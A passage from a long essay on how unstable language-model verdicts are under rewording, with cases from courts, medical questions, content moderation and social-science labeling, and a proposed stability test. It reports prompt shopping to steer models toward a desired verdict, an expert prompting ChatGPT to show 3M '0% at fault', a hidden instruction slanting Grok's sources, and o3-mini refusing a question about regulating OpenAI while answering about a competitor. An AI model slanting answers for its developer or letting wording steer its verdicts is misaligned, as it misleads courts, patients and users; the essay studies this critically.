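We have no general reason to expect a classifier to ignore wording, because a paraphrase changes its input and can move a case near the decision boundary to the other side. The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested also write no text, and all of them had a position bias. A classifier can be built to resist such changes, but showing that it does requires evidence from new paraphrases of difficult cases.

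The builders have a good argument for valuing consistency. Gandall and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that would tell people in advance whether an act is legal and later rule the same way. Snell could have asked such a system about his insurance before he dug the pit, and even a debatable answer would have let him buy different cover. Arbitrus doesn't issue advance rulings, partly because of legal doubts about an arbitrator's impartiality. Such a system would also have to give the same answer when the wording changed, since Snell would describe the job one way beforehand and the injured girl's lawyer would describe it differently afterwards.

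### Returning "no stable answer"

A system can abstain instead of forcing a verdict. It asks the question in several wordings and orders, using more than one model if possible, and measures how much the verdicts agree. If agreement falls below a threshold chosen in advance, it returns "no stable answer" and sends the case to a person.

This is useful only if instability picks out the cases that people find difficult. Nakamura and colleagues provide the best evidence that it can. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models and three human coders apply the same instructions. They measured disagreement among models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models giving one of two answers, so the measure is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, model disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where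 the three people were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split, which is about the value if two of the 13 models differed from the rest. The gap was nearly the same in the other seven studies. Most models were also more sensitive to small prompt changes on the texts that divided people.

This result is more encouraging than the one for the split appeals, but the split-appeals experiment included no easy cases. Nakamura and colleagues sampled easy and hard texts together and measured disagreement between models. Repeated runs of one model could also flag ambiguous texts, but less reliably. The study's figures are averages and don't show what share of disputed texts a given threshold would catch.

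Abstention will also miss cases where a model is stable but people disagree with it. For example, a test of stability alone could easily let through GPT-4's verdict on the sculptor's bathtub.

The number of cases sent to people, and therefore the cost of review, depends heavily on the thresholds for calling a case unresolved. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model judged chatbot answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. Its verdicts were unanimous for 26.4% of prompts. With the default thresholds, 46.4% were unresolved, but other reasonable thresholds put that share anywhere from 33.6% (168 prompts) to 54.4% (272 prompts).

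Someone who needs a total rather than individual verdicts may be able to leave the unclear cases unresolved. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting them all as "no" to get a lower limit and all as "yes" to get an upper one. If 50 of 100 posts are clearly hate speech, 30 clearly aren't and 20 are ambiguous, the share of hate speech is between 50% and 70%, provided the clear labels are right. Coding every unclear post as "no" could raise agreement between coders, but it would hide that range.

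When a case goes to a person, the model's verdict can still influence the result. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that models appeared to perform significantly better when the reference labels came from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions. The American Arbitration Association says in *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* that it launched a system in November 2025 that evaluates claims and prepares draft awards, with a human in the loop. An arbitrator who reads the draft first may defer to it in the same way. The human decision would be a more independent check if the arbitrator formed a provisional view before reading the draft.

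## What unstable verdicts do in courts, clinics, moderation and research

Unstable verdicts can do harm in at least three ways. Two homeowners with identical trampolines may get opposite answers about their insurance. An insurer or an injured guest may look for the wording that gives the answer they want. Someone who adds up thousands of verdicts, for example to compare hate speech on two platforms, may get a wrong total and draw a wrong conclusion. Almost all the measurements come from experiments, and the examples from live use come mainly from courts.

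### Prompt shopping for a trampoline

Newsom thought chatbots would be harder to manipulate than dictionaries. A judge can search several dictionaries for a helpful definition, but Newsom saw less risk of "chatbot shopping", at least if judges disclosed how they did their research. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, tested that view by trying to steer a model on the two questions he had asked. They used Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, at a temperature of 0.1 and with a fixed seed, so that others could reproduce the replies.

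The model's answer to Newsom's exact question was that installing an in-ground trampoline "can be considered a form of landscaping", although "hardscaping" was more accurate. When the question was followed by "If not, what would you call it?", the answer was that the job "is not typically considered" landscaping. The added sentence makes no claim about trampolines, and a judge might include it out of curiosity, but it isn't perfectly neutral because it invites another name for the job.

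Waldon and colleagues' result for "physically restrained" is weaker. When asked for the phrase's ordinary meaning, the model described physical force, tying up and confinement. When asked what kinds of meanings people associate with the phrase, it listed six, including a feeling of being held back emotionally. The researchers regard the two replies as contradictory, but the second still began with restraint "by physical means", and a question about several meanings ought to produce a longer list.

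They call the exercise a proof of concept because they used one small model and one seed, and larger models may be harder to steer. They also collected only one reply per prompt, so chance could have contributed to the changes, though probably not much at such a low temperature.

Waldon and colleagues also report that Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert tested ChatGPT itself by asking it Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. It answered "yes" 68 times, said 18 times that the job could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that the answer depended on some condition. At those rates, two people who each asked once would get different kinds of reply 49% of the time. Someone who wanted a qualified answer would have a 69% chance of getting at least one by asking the same question three times.

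Lee and Egbert also told ChatGPT that its "yes" was incorrect and repeated the question. It then replied that landscaping typically doesn't include such an installation. Waldon and colleagues find this less worrying, because no judge would publish such an exchange. But a party to a lawsuit could publish only the last question and answer. Earlier conversations may also affect answers in a new chat, since ChatGPT by default carries information over from them unless the user chooses a temporary chat.

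Full disclosure would therefore have to include the discarded prompts as well as the final one. Software that rewrites prompts automatically makes it easy to try many versions, and Waldon and colleagues expect it could help people find neutral-sounding wordings that favor one side.

The company that makes the model may also have an interest in the answer. In *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can change a model's answers through training, hidden instructions and filters. In one example, users discovered that xAI had instructed Grok 3 to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company's head of engineering said an employee had made the change without asking and that it had since been reversed. In another, OpenAI's o3-mini refused to suggest existing laws as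 models for regulating companies like OpenAI, but answered when the question was about a competitor, Anthropic. The Grok case shows that a company can slant answers without users' knowledge. The o3-mini comparison is weaker evidence, because refusals can also vary from run to run. Neither example shows that a company has altered the meaning of a word in a legal dispute.

### Three judges and a dog in a hot car

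All three opinions in the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Ross v. United States* (2025) discuss ChatGPT. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car for over an hour on a 98°F (37°C) day, with the windows open a few inches. The trial court convicted her of animal cruelty. The appeals court reversed 2–1 because the prosecution had not proved how hot the car was or that the dog showed signs of distress. The judges disagreed about how far common sense could fill those gaps.

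Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car under those conditions for an hour and twenty minutes, and it replied that it is "very harmful". His three law clerks asked the same question and got slightly different replies, all beginning with "Yes". Deahl then asked about leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C), the facts of an older case in which the court had reversed a conviction. ChatGPT's reply amounted to "it depends". He thought this contrast matched his own common sense, but wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge.

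Judge Vijay Shanker, writing for the majority, checked ChatGPT against another precedent. In a theft-related case, the court had held that the evidence wasn't enough to prove that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. When Shanker asked ChatGPT what such a car would have been worth, it estimated $3,000 to $5,000. He concluded that its analysis didn't match at least one of the court's decisions. In response, Deahl asked ChatGPT whether the car would be worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt". It replied that the car probably would, but that certainty depended on factors such as mileage and condition. When he added the same legal standard to the question about the dog, ChatGPT still answered yes.

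The exchange about the Intrepid shows how much a judge can learn by asking a more precise question, but it is not an example of a verdict flipping. The most likely price of a car can differ from the price someone can prove beyond a reasonable doubt, so both replies could be right.

The facts Deahl put in his prompt matter more. He mentioned the open windows but not the shade, which the majority considered important and he considered slight, so he had taken a side on a disputed fact before ChatGPT replied. Four replies beginning with "Yes" suggest that the answer was stable when people repeated his question, but they can't show what ChatGPT would have answered about a shaded car.

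In a concurring opinion, Judge John Howard praised both colleagues for using ChatGPT to think about the problem without delegating the decision to it. He worried more about security. A judge who uploads briefs to a chatbot, for example, could reveal who is on a panel before the court announces it. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have affected the outcome. The majority relied on gaps in the trial evidence, and Deahl called his own use of the chatbot "color commentary".

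### AI output in expert evidence

An interested party's choice of prompt mattered more in a lawsuit over a 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, which killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. The plaintiffs blamed several companies, including 3M, which they accused of failing to service the factory's gas detection system properly. *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’* (Koebler, 2026) reports that an expert witness hired by 3M used ChatGPT to write significant portions of his report. His prompts asked for an "exceptional" report that would show 3M to be 0% at fault. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

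Competent experts can disagree about how to divide fault for an accident, and in this case the prompt supplied the answer. This shows a prompt steering ChatGPT in actual use, but it doesn't show how unstable the verdict was, because nobody appears to have run a neutral version of the prompt for comparison. The plaintiffs could challenge the method only because the prompts became known.

Prompts can also shape an expert's opinion earlier, by determining which documents she reads. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), an article from a company that sells litigation tools, describes a case in which an expert's team used AI prompts to choose documents for her review. The district judge held that those prompts were part of the basis for her opinions under Rule 26, the federal rule on what each side must disclose. Nobody had kept a complete record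 of them. A document's relevance is often borderline, so different wording could have given her different documents, and the other side can't test that without the prompts.

Other AI failures in court have little to do with stability. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* describes an Army nurse's lawsuit against a supplement maker. A federal judge ended the suit after finding that a key expert had destroyed his credibility with a report containing false citations generated by a bot. A citation to a source that doesn't exist is wrong even if a model produces it consistently.

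None of these cases documents anyone being harmed because a model gave one verdict when it could easily have given the other. Such harm would be hard to prove, because someone would need the original prompt, access to the same version of the model and a reason to run the question again. Most people see only one answer and have no reason to doubt it, so the lack of documented victims is weak evidence that there are few.

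### The same patient in different words

Doctors and patients describe the same symptoms differently, so a model that is sensitive to wording could give two similar patients different diagnoses. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 multiple-choice medical questions, half from each of two public datasets. GPT-4o mini reworded each question in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations, changing the sentence structure or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

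The researchers checked unusually carefully that the rewordings were equivalent. They first used three language-inference models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, and kept a rewording only if at least two classified it and the original as implying each other. Two other models and a licensed clinician then reviewed the remaining 1,776. The clinician made the final decision on any that those two models had rejected, leaving 1,761.

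Alkaeed and colleagues gave reworded multiple-choice questions to 16 open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some of them trained for medicine. They read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so random sampling could not cause a change. Depending on the model and dataset, between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed the answer. On 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Medical training didn't reliably make the answers more stable.

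The lowest of those figures, 15%, belongs to Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, one of the least useful models. It answered only 29% of the questions in that dataset correctly with the original wording, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. When a rewording moves a model from one wrong diagnosis to another, this measure counts it as stable because the answer is still wrong. The highest figure, 37%, belongs to a medical version of Qwen 3, which was the most accurate model on the same questions, at 72%. A hospital that chose a model by this measure alone could end up with one that consistently gives wrong answers.

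Reframing the question and replacing clinical language with everyday language were among the changes that most often altered answers. If this carries over to practice, a patient who types "short of breath" may get a different answer from one who types "dyspnea". The models' confidence often stayed about the same when the answer changed, so it was of little use as a warning.

Compression also affected stability. The main experiment used compressed models, which store their numbers with fewer digits to save memory. On one dataset, 7% of rewordings changed the answer of the compressed Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, compared with 3% for the uncompressed version. The share of questions with a change in correctness rose from 12% to 20%. The effect varied by model and dataset, and for two of the eight models tested with and without compression, the share of questions with such a change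 fell on one dataset. A clinic that compresses a model to run it on its own computers would have to test the compressed version.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), a second study by the same lead author, adds little. It tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on about 100 medical exam questions per condition. The share of valid responses was 98% to 99% with the original questions and 93% to 95% after changes to the sentence structure, but those figures don't show how often a diagnosis changed. In one worked example, about a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, the model's diagnosis changed from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary edema. The example omits the reworded question, so readers can't check that it still described the same patient. One of the study's sample word substitutions replaces "auscultation"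 (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used to listen).

Both studies tested models on exam questions with accepted answers. No patient received a diagnosis from these models, and a doctor would normally ask further questions. The first study gives good evidence that small open-weight models can change their answers when a question's meaning stays the same, but neither study establishes how often the best current models do so.

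### Which posts come down

A platform that uses a language model to find hate speech has to choose a model and a prompt. Suppose it compares two prompts on 10,000 posts, and each gives the right verdict on 90% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the prompts will give different verdicts on about 1,800 posts (18%). The platform has no reason to prefer either prompt on average accuracy, but its choice determines whether each of those 1,800 posts stays up.

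The changes can also all go in the same direction. In the *Safety-Flag* tests, swapping the option letters more than halved a Llama model's wrongful flags. A platform that made a similar change during a routine update would start allowing many posts it would have removed the week before, without changing its rules.

*Large Language Model Hacking*, a study of how social scientists use models to label text, included three tasks about hate speech. On these, as on its other tasks, someone could usually find a model and prompt that led to a wrong conclusion about the posts as a group. But the researchers had removed the texts on which human labelers disagreed, so the results don't cover the most contested posts.

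The study also can't show which speakers would be most affected by the inconsistency. For two of the three hate-speech tasks, it compared only posts with and without particular keywords, not groups of authors. The burden would probably fall on people whose ordinary posts are close to the boundary, such as those who reclaim a slur or quote an insult to condemn it. A small change in the margin could remove their posts but leave posts on uncontroversial subjects untouched. Testing this would require running several equally accurate prompts on posts by known groups of authors and comparing how often each group's verdicts changed. Evidence from live moderation would be harder to get, because users whose posts are removed normally see neither the prompt nor the verdict another prompt would have given.

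### Wrong conclusions from many labels

When researchers label thousands of texts, individual mistakes cancel out if they fall evenly on the groups the researchers are comparing. Suppose two parties' manifestos contain 1,000 sentences each, and 300 in each are economically right-wing. A model wrongly labels 50 more sentences as right-wing, so 97.5% of its labels are correct. If 25 of those sentences come from each party, the totals are equal at 325. If all 50 come from one party, the totals are 350 and 300, and a standard test finds a significant difference (p = 0.02).

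*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often this kind of error changes a conclusion. Eighteen models labeled texts for 37 tasks from 21 published datasets, using five to seven prompts per task at temperature 0, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, first with human labels and then with each set of model labels. They treated the conclusion from the human labels as correct.

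| Source of labels | Found a difference that wasn't there | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o produced false differences more than three times as often as random labels did. Random labels treat both groups alike, so they mostly hide differences, but a model can create one by making more mistakes on one group than on the other. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy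 but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

These are the risks for an honest researcher who picks a reasonable model and prompt. A researcher who tries many combinations to get a desired result can produce a false finding far more often. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Among hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%.

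Those figures overstate how many such results a careful reader would accept, because the 18 models include very small ones whose labels were hardly more useful than random labels. With only the seven best models, shopping for a model and prompt could still create a false difference for about 70% of the hypotheses and hide a real one for 68%. A reviewer who saw only the chosen model and prompt would have no obvious reason to object to either.

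Conclusions were most often wrong near the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), where error rates approached 70%. Some of those errors are minor, since a shift in p from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as an error though the evidence has barely changed. But error rates remained substantial far from the threshold. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by an average of about 40%.

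The prompt's level of detail and whether it included worked examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that the researchers could explain. Prompt shopping can still succeed, because a rewording can change a particular result even if no style of prompt is better on average. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced false differences to about 10%, but such a small sample will miss many real ones.

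This experiment doesn't identify any published finding that is wrong. The researchers reused published data but generated their own hypotheses, and their best model, GPT-4o, is now well out of date. They also removed texts on which people disagreed, which probably made the labeling easier than it would be for contested categories. But the practice they tested is common. They reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text for social science, and 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. More than half of those 85 did not address how to validate the model's labels.

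## How stable a verdict should be before it counts

No accepted threshold exists for how stable a model's verdict must be before an insurer, a court or a moderator may act on it. People have proposed or borrowed several standards. Some compare the model with whatever it would replace, some concern the method behind the verdict, and a few specify a number.

### Better than the alternatives

Arbel and Hoffman set the lowest standard. They wrote that using language models to interpret contracts is "good enough for many cases" where courts now use costlier and arguably less certain methods. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that Arbel and Hoffman were more tentative later in the same article, asking whether the method was good enough "if not today then soon".

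The comparison is fair because a court has to decide the case somehow and every method has faults. Kevin Tobia, who ran the survey about vehicles in the park, also tested dictionaries and corpus linguistics, which infers a word's meaning from large collections of real text. Judges who used neither tool matched ordinary people's answers more closely than either tool did. A model could plausibly do better than both tools.

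But nobody can compare a model with a dictionary before deciding how to use the model. Arbel and Hoffman took an insurance dispute that followed Hurricane Katrina and asked whether a "flood" can be man-made. Models represent text as lists of numbers that work like coordinates, so researchers can measure how close two texts are. Using ten models, Arbel and Hoffman measured how close the policy's wording was to various natural and man-made causes of flooding. The two kinds of cause were mixed together, which they took as cheap, objective support for the view that a flood can be man-made.

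Grimmelman and colleagues reran the analysis in a few hours for about $50. They then changed the reference point for the measurements and the way ten models were put on a common scale. Changing only the scale weakened the result. Changing only the reference point made the method fail its own quality check, which used unrelated terms. Changing both reversed the conclusion. The method is cheap, but anyone who calls it good enough has to say which of the four versions they mean.

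A related standard is that a model should be at least as consistent as the people it replaces. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who favors using AI to decide cases, argues that dividing judicial power among many judges makes outcomes unpredictable and that a single AI would solve the problem. That would require every court to use the same model, prompt and settings, and lawyers would still choose how to describe the facts.

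A human judge's consistency is also hard to measure, because the judge remembers the case and can't consider the same question afresh 20 times. Disagreement among judges is easier to observe, but it corresponds to disagreement among models, not to variation across repeated runs of one model. A quirk in a shared model would also affect everyone's cases, not just those before one judge.

Unikowsky sees a danger in giving all judicial power to one system, and suggests adding a "random ideological factor" to its answers. Grimmelman and colleagues reply that a diverse judiciary is valuable because judges approach cases differently, and that different results have no value in themselves. If they are right, it is a mistake to aim for a model that disagrees with itself as often as judges disagree with each other.

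### Reliable methods in court

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert witness must show that the testimony will probably help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The rule sets no numerical threshold. It already covers an expert who relies on a model, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers a model's output through someone who merely typed the question and printed the answer. A federal advisory committee drafted Rule 707 to close that gap.

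Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The public could comment on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026, and in June 2026 the committee that oversees all the federal rules sent it back for revision and further study, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away from taking effect. The advisory committee then scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from LCJ, which represents corporations and defense lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

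The draft is still worth reading because the committee had to spell out what would make an AI output reliable. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, sets out the revised text in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A party offering AI output without an expert witness would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements and notify the other side. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that indicate a low error rate.

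In a note to the draft, the committee lists what a judge would usually consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. If the judge admitted the output, the opponent might still attack it by showing "prior inconsistencies", which for a language model would presumably include flips.

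A verdict on the trampoline would easily meet some of these conditions. For example, anyone can reproduce an answer from an open-weight model with a fixed seed and batch-invariant software. The error rate is harder to establish, because nobody can count errors on a question without an agreed answer. Furman's examples of the technology the committee had in mind are facial recognition and software that compares two works of art. A face belongs to a particular person, so testers can find out how often facial recognition is wrong. To measure errors on "landscaping", a party would need a substitute for the right answer, such as a survey.

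The rule also would not have applied to Judge Newsom, since he consulted the chatbots himself and no party offered their replies as evidence. Grimmelman and colleagues compare this to recruiting an expert whom nobody screens or cross-examines. Scher (2025) argues in *Beyond Words* that it may even be an improper ex parte communication, meaning one that a judge has without the parties. It is debatable whether typing a question into a chatbot counts as communicating with anyone. A stronger, practical objection is that neither side can propose a different wording before the judge reads the answer.

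Courts have dealt with a similar problem in trademark cases for decades. They may need to know whether shoppers take "Fish-Fri" to mean one company's coating mix or any coating mix for fish. Parties commission surveys on such questions, and more than 1,000 appear in reported cases from 1991 to 2012. The expert who runs a survey has to justify how they chose respondents, presented the marks and ordered the questions, as well as their control questions, which show how many people would give the same answer anyway. The opposing side attacks these choices, and judges give less weight to flawed surveys. Even a good survey is only one factor in deciding whether consumers are likely to be confused.

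Grimmelman and colleagues imagine the same procedure for language models. Each side would commission a study, and opposing counsel would ask why the expert chose one company's model over another's, or wrote "plaintiff" in the prompt instead of a name. The second question matters because GPT-4's willingness to answer depended heavily on which spouse was called Jennie.

The analogy to trademark law is limited. In a trademark case, the court wants to know what consumers think, so their answers are direct evidence, but a model's answers about "landscaping" are at best an estimate of what people would say.

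### Numbers from research and a duty in European law

Content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories, has numerical thresholds. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. With two equally common categories, an alpha of 0.80 corresponds to disagreement on about 10% of items, and an alpha of 0.667 to disagreement on about 17%.

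These thresholds could help a platform that labels 10,000 posts, but not someone classifying one trampoline, because alpha can't measure agreement on a single question. Krippendorff thought the threshold should depend on how serious a wrong conclusion would be, and that it should be much higher for research that informs a legal decision than for scholarly exploration.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical threshold. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

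The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help a court interpret the law or apply it to facts. It doesn't include handling property insurance claims or moderating hate speech. A European judge's tool for interpreting "landscaping" would therefore probably be covered, while the insurer's tool for the same question would not. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses, so a provider has to check which timetable now applies.

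Even where Article 15 applies, people can disagree about what consistency means. A provider could show that its system's average accuracy stays the same from month to month, but the tests of prompt templates showed that average accuracy can hold steady while many individual answers change.

### Stable and useless

A model's verdicts can be stable and still be poor evidence of the right answer. The one-billion-parameter Llama answered "covered" in every insurance scenario, while the instruction-tuned Llama with eight billion parameters, asked the same plain yes-or-no question, answered "not covered" every time.

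The smaller model matched the majority of people 61% of the time and the larger one 39%. These rates reflect only how often each verdict happened to be popular. Rewording the question exposed the smaller model's habit, but it would not expose a model that understood every question and always applied a professional landscaper's definition. That model's answers would be stable but still misrepresent ordinary usage.

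Purushothama and colleagues would disqualify a model that was not robust to changes in wording or did not agree with ordinary people. GPT-4 disagreed with the majority in about one case in six, which they consider enough to defeat the purpose of consulting it.

This is the epistemic gap that Grimmelman and colleagues describe, and they think closing the reliability gap does not close it. They imagine a court that always interprets a contract in favor of the party with the longer name. Nobody would accept this rule, even though it would be easy to apply and perfectly predictable.

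They also argue that some ways of improving reliability make the epistemic problem worse. If a court settles on one model, one prompt and one seed, the answer will repeat, but the choice of setup is now arbitrary, and the court has to explain why it chose that model and prompt when others give the opposite answer. This is a strong argument against picking a setup merely because it is stable, but it has less force against picking the one that performs best on an outside benchmark.

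Finding the benchmark is the hard part. Newsom was reassured that the chatbots' definitions were consistent and matched his own sense of the words. If they had been consistent but differed from it, he would have had no independent way to decide who was mistaken. Unikowsky found that Claude reached the same result as the US Supreme Court in 27 of 37 cases, but he often found Claude more persuasive in the other ten. That means he was no longer using the court's decisions as the test.

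Scher used court decisions as a benchmark for a narrower question, whether a legal text is ambiguous. GPT-4 Turbo's assessment differed from the court's in half of eight federal appeals, the rate expected from coin tossing. With only eight cases, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The benchmark is also uncertain, because judges disagree about how clear a text must be to count as unambiguous.

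Consent might make up for some of this uncertainty. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the parties to a contract could agree in advance on a model and a way of prompting it. Grimmelmann and colleagues answer that the details that change the outcome are often specific to the dispute, so the parties might as well negotiate the dispute itself. Snell's insurer, for example, could have defined "landscaping" in a sentence. This objection is less convincing for disputes that nobody foresees, which are one reason people agree to arbitration. But an advance agreement is of little use once the model it names has been withdrawn, as happened to the one in Arbel and Hoffman's study.

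### An illustrative test

The following test is only an illustration, based on several of these standards. No court or regulator uses it, and people could reasonably choose different percentages.

Suppose Snell and his insurer agree that the models' verdict on the trampoline may be given some weight. Before anyone runs the question, a neutral administrator files a dated plan with the court. The plan specifies the wordings, the models and their settings, the number of runs, how to classify replies such as "it depends", and how much disagreement among the answers will fail the test. Nobody may add wordings once results start coming in.

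Most of the wordings come from people with no stake in the case, who all see the same photographs and short description of the job. Each side then contributes up to ten wordings of its own.

An experiment by Grimmelman and colleagues shows why both sides need this right. They asked GPT-3.5 Newsom's two questions 1,000 times. When the first question was "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?", the model's answer on whether installing the trampoline was landscaping was "yes" about twice as often as "no". When it was "whats landscaping mean?", the answer was "no" six times as often as "yes". Both are natural ways to ask, but the odds of a "yes" differ by a factor of about 12, so Snell's lawyer would submit the formal version and the insurer's lawyer the casual one.

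A limit of ten wordings doesn't stop a lawyer from trying thousands in private and submitting the most favorable. Both sides therefore submit their wordings before the administrator draws three models by lot from the registered pool. This makes it harder to exploit one model's quirks, but it protects little against a bias that all the models share. People who haven't seen any of the models' answers check that all the wordings are versions of the same question.

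With each wording, the administrator also gives the models two clear cases as controls. A model has to classify planting a hedge as landscaping and rewiring a kitchen as something else, so a model that answers "yes" to everything fails. The administrator randomizes the order of the options for each wording.

How much agreement to require depends on how the verdict will be used and how serious a mistake would be. The last column of the table shows how many neutral wordings must all produce the same verdict to give 95% confidence that the true rate of dissent is below the limit.

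| Role of the verdict | Limit on dissent | Wordings that must all agree |
|---|---|---|
| A lead that someone will check | None | None |
| One piece of evidence among several | 20% | 14 |
| The deciding factor, easy to reverse (hiding a post until an appeal) | 10% | 29 |
| The deciding factor, hard to reverse (refusing an insurance claim) | 5% | 59 |
| The deciding factor, with very high stakes | 1% | 299 |

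Stability hardly matters when a verdict is used only as a lead. Grimmelmann and colleagues mention tossing a coin over a difficult choice and noticing whether the result feels wrong, which works even if the coin is biased. A model's argument that the trampoline is landscaping could help a judge in a similar way, by raising a point to look into. If the judge starts to treat the argument's persuasiveness as a sign that it is right, the judge is using the verdict as evidence, and it should meet the standard for evidence.

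A verdict must meet two further conditions before it can decide the matter. No wording that either side submitted and that passed the equivalence check may reverse it. The models must also have matched people's answers on similar cases, because the rest of the test measures only stability. If a verdict fails any part of the test, the system abstains and a person decides without it.

### What 59 wordings cost

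The numbers of wordings in the table follow from the same reasoning as for repeated draws. If a proportion d of all wordings would produce the opposite verdict, the chance that n independently sampled wordings all agree is

(1 − d)^n

With d at 5%, this first falls below one in 20 at 59 wordings.

This protection also causes many good verdicts to fail. If the true rate of dissent is 2%, well within the limit, 59 wordings will all agree only 30% of the time. The plan can allow one or two dissents, but then it needs more wordings to give the same confidence.

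| Dissents allowed | Wordings needed | Passes if true dissent is 1% | Passes if it is 2% | Passes if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% | 5% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% | 5% |

The administrator has to choose a row before the test begins. If they start with 59 wordings, see one dissent and then move to 93, the verdict has two chances to pass, and the 5% in the last column no longer applies.

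The test is stricter than it may look. The clear case in the earlier examples had a margin of 2.94, which produces "yes" 95% of the time at a temperature of 1. With one run per wording, this case would fail 19 times out of 20 even if the wording made no difference. A verdict needs a margin of about 4.4 to have an even chance of passing. At a temperature of 0, the same case would pass unless a wording moved the margin by more than 2.94, so a party that wants the verdict to pass will ask for that setting. That would be reasonable if the system making the decision will also run at 0, though the test would then measure little besides the effect of wording.

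The 95% confidence also depends on independent sampling. If one program writes all fifty-nine paraphrases of a sentence, they are likely to share that program's patterns of wording. The lawyers' wordings aren't a random sample either, so the test treats them separately.

Running the models costs very little, since three models, 59 wordings and three cases (the trampoline and the two controls) come to 531 short replies. Most of the expense is in recruiting people to write the wordings. But anyone who has recruited 59 people to word a question about the trampoline could instead ask them whether it is landscaping. Their answers would measure ordinary usage directly, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Scher objects that surveys are slow and can cost thousands of dollars, but that is a small sum in a dispute over millions, as in the Famiglio divorce.

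So a survey is probably better value for a single lawsuit. The test makes more sense for an insurer or a platform that will put the same kind of question to a model thousands of times. Such a company can collect a large set of question templates once, reuse them, and compare the models' answers with people's on a sample of its own cases.

A strict threshold also leaves many questions undecided. Even GPT-4 rarely gave the same answer across all nine insurance wordings. Some of those wordings were awkward, and newer models are more consistent, but no published test has measured how many contested questions a current model would answer the same way under 59 natural wordings.

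### Two objections

One objection is that nobody tests whether a human judge would rule the same way if the lawyers had used different synonyms. Judges also choose among dictionaries, sometimes to suit the result they prefer, and according to Scher they give little explanation. Requiring a model to reach the same verdict under 59 wordings while accepting one dictionary definition from a judge looks like a double standard.

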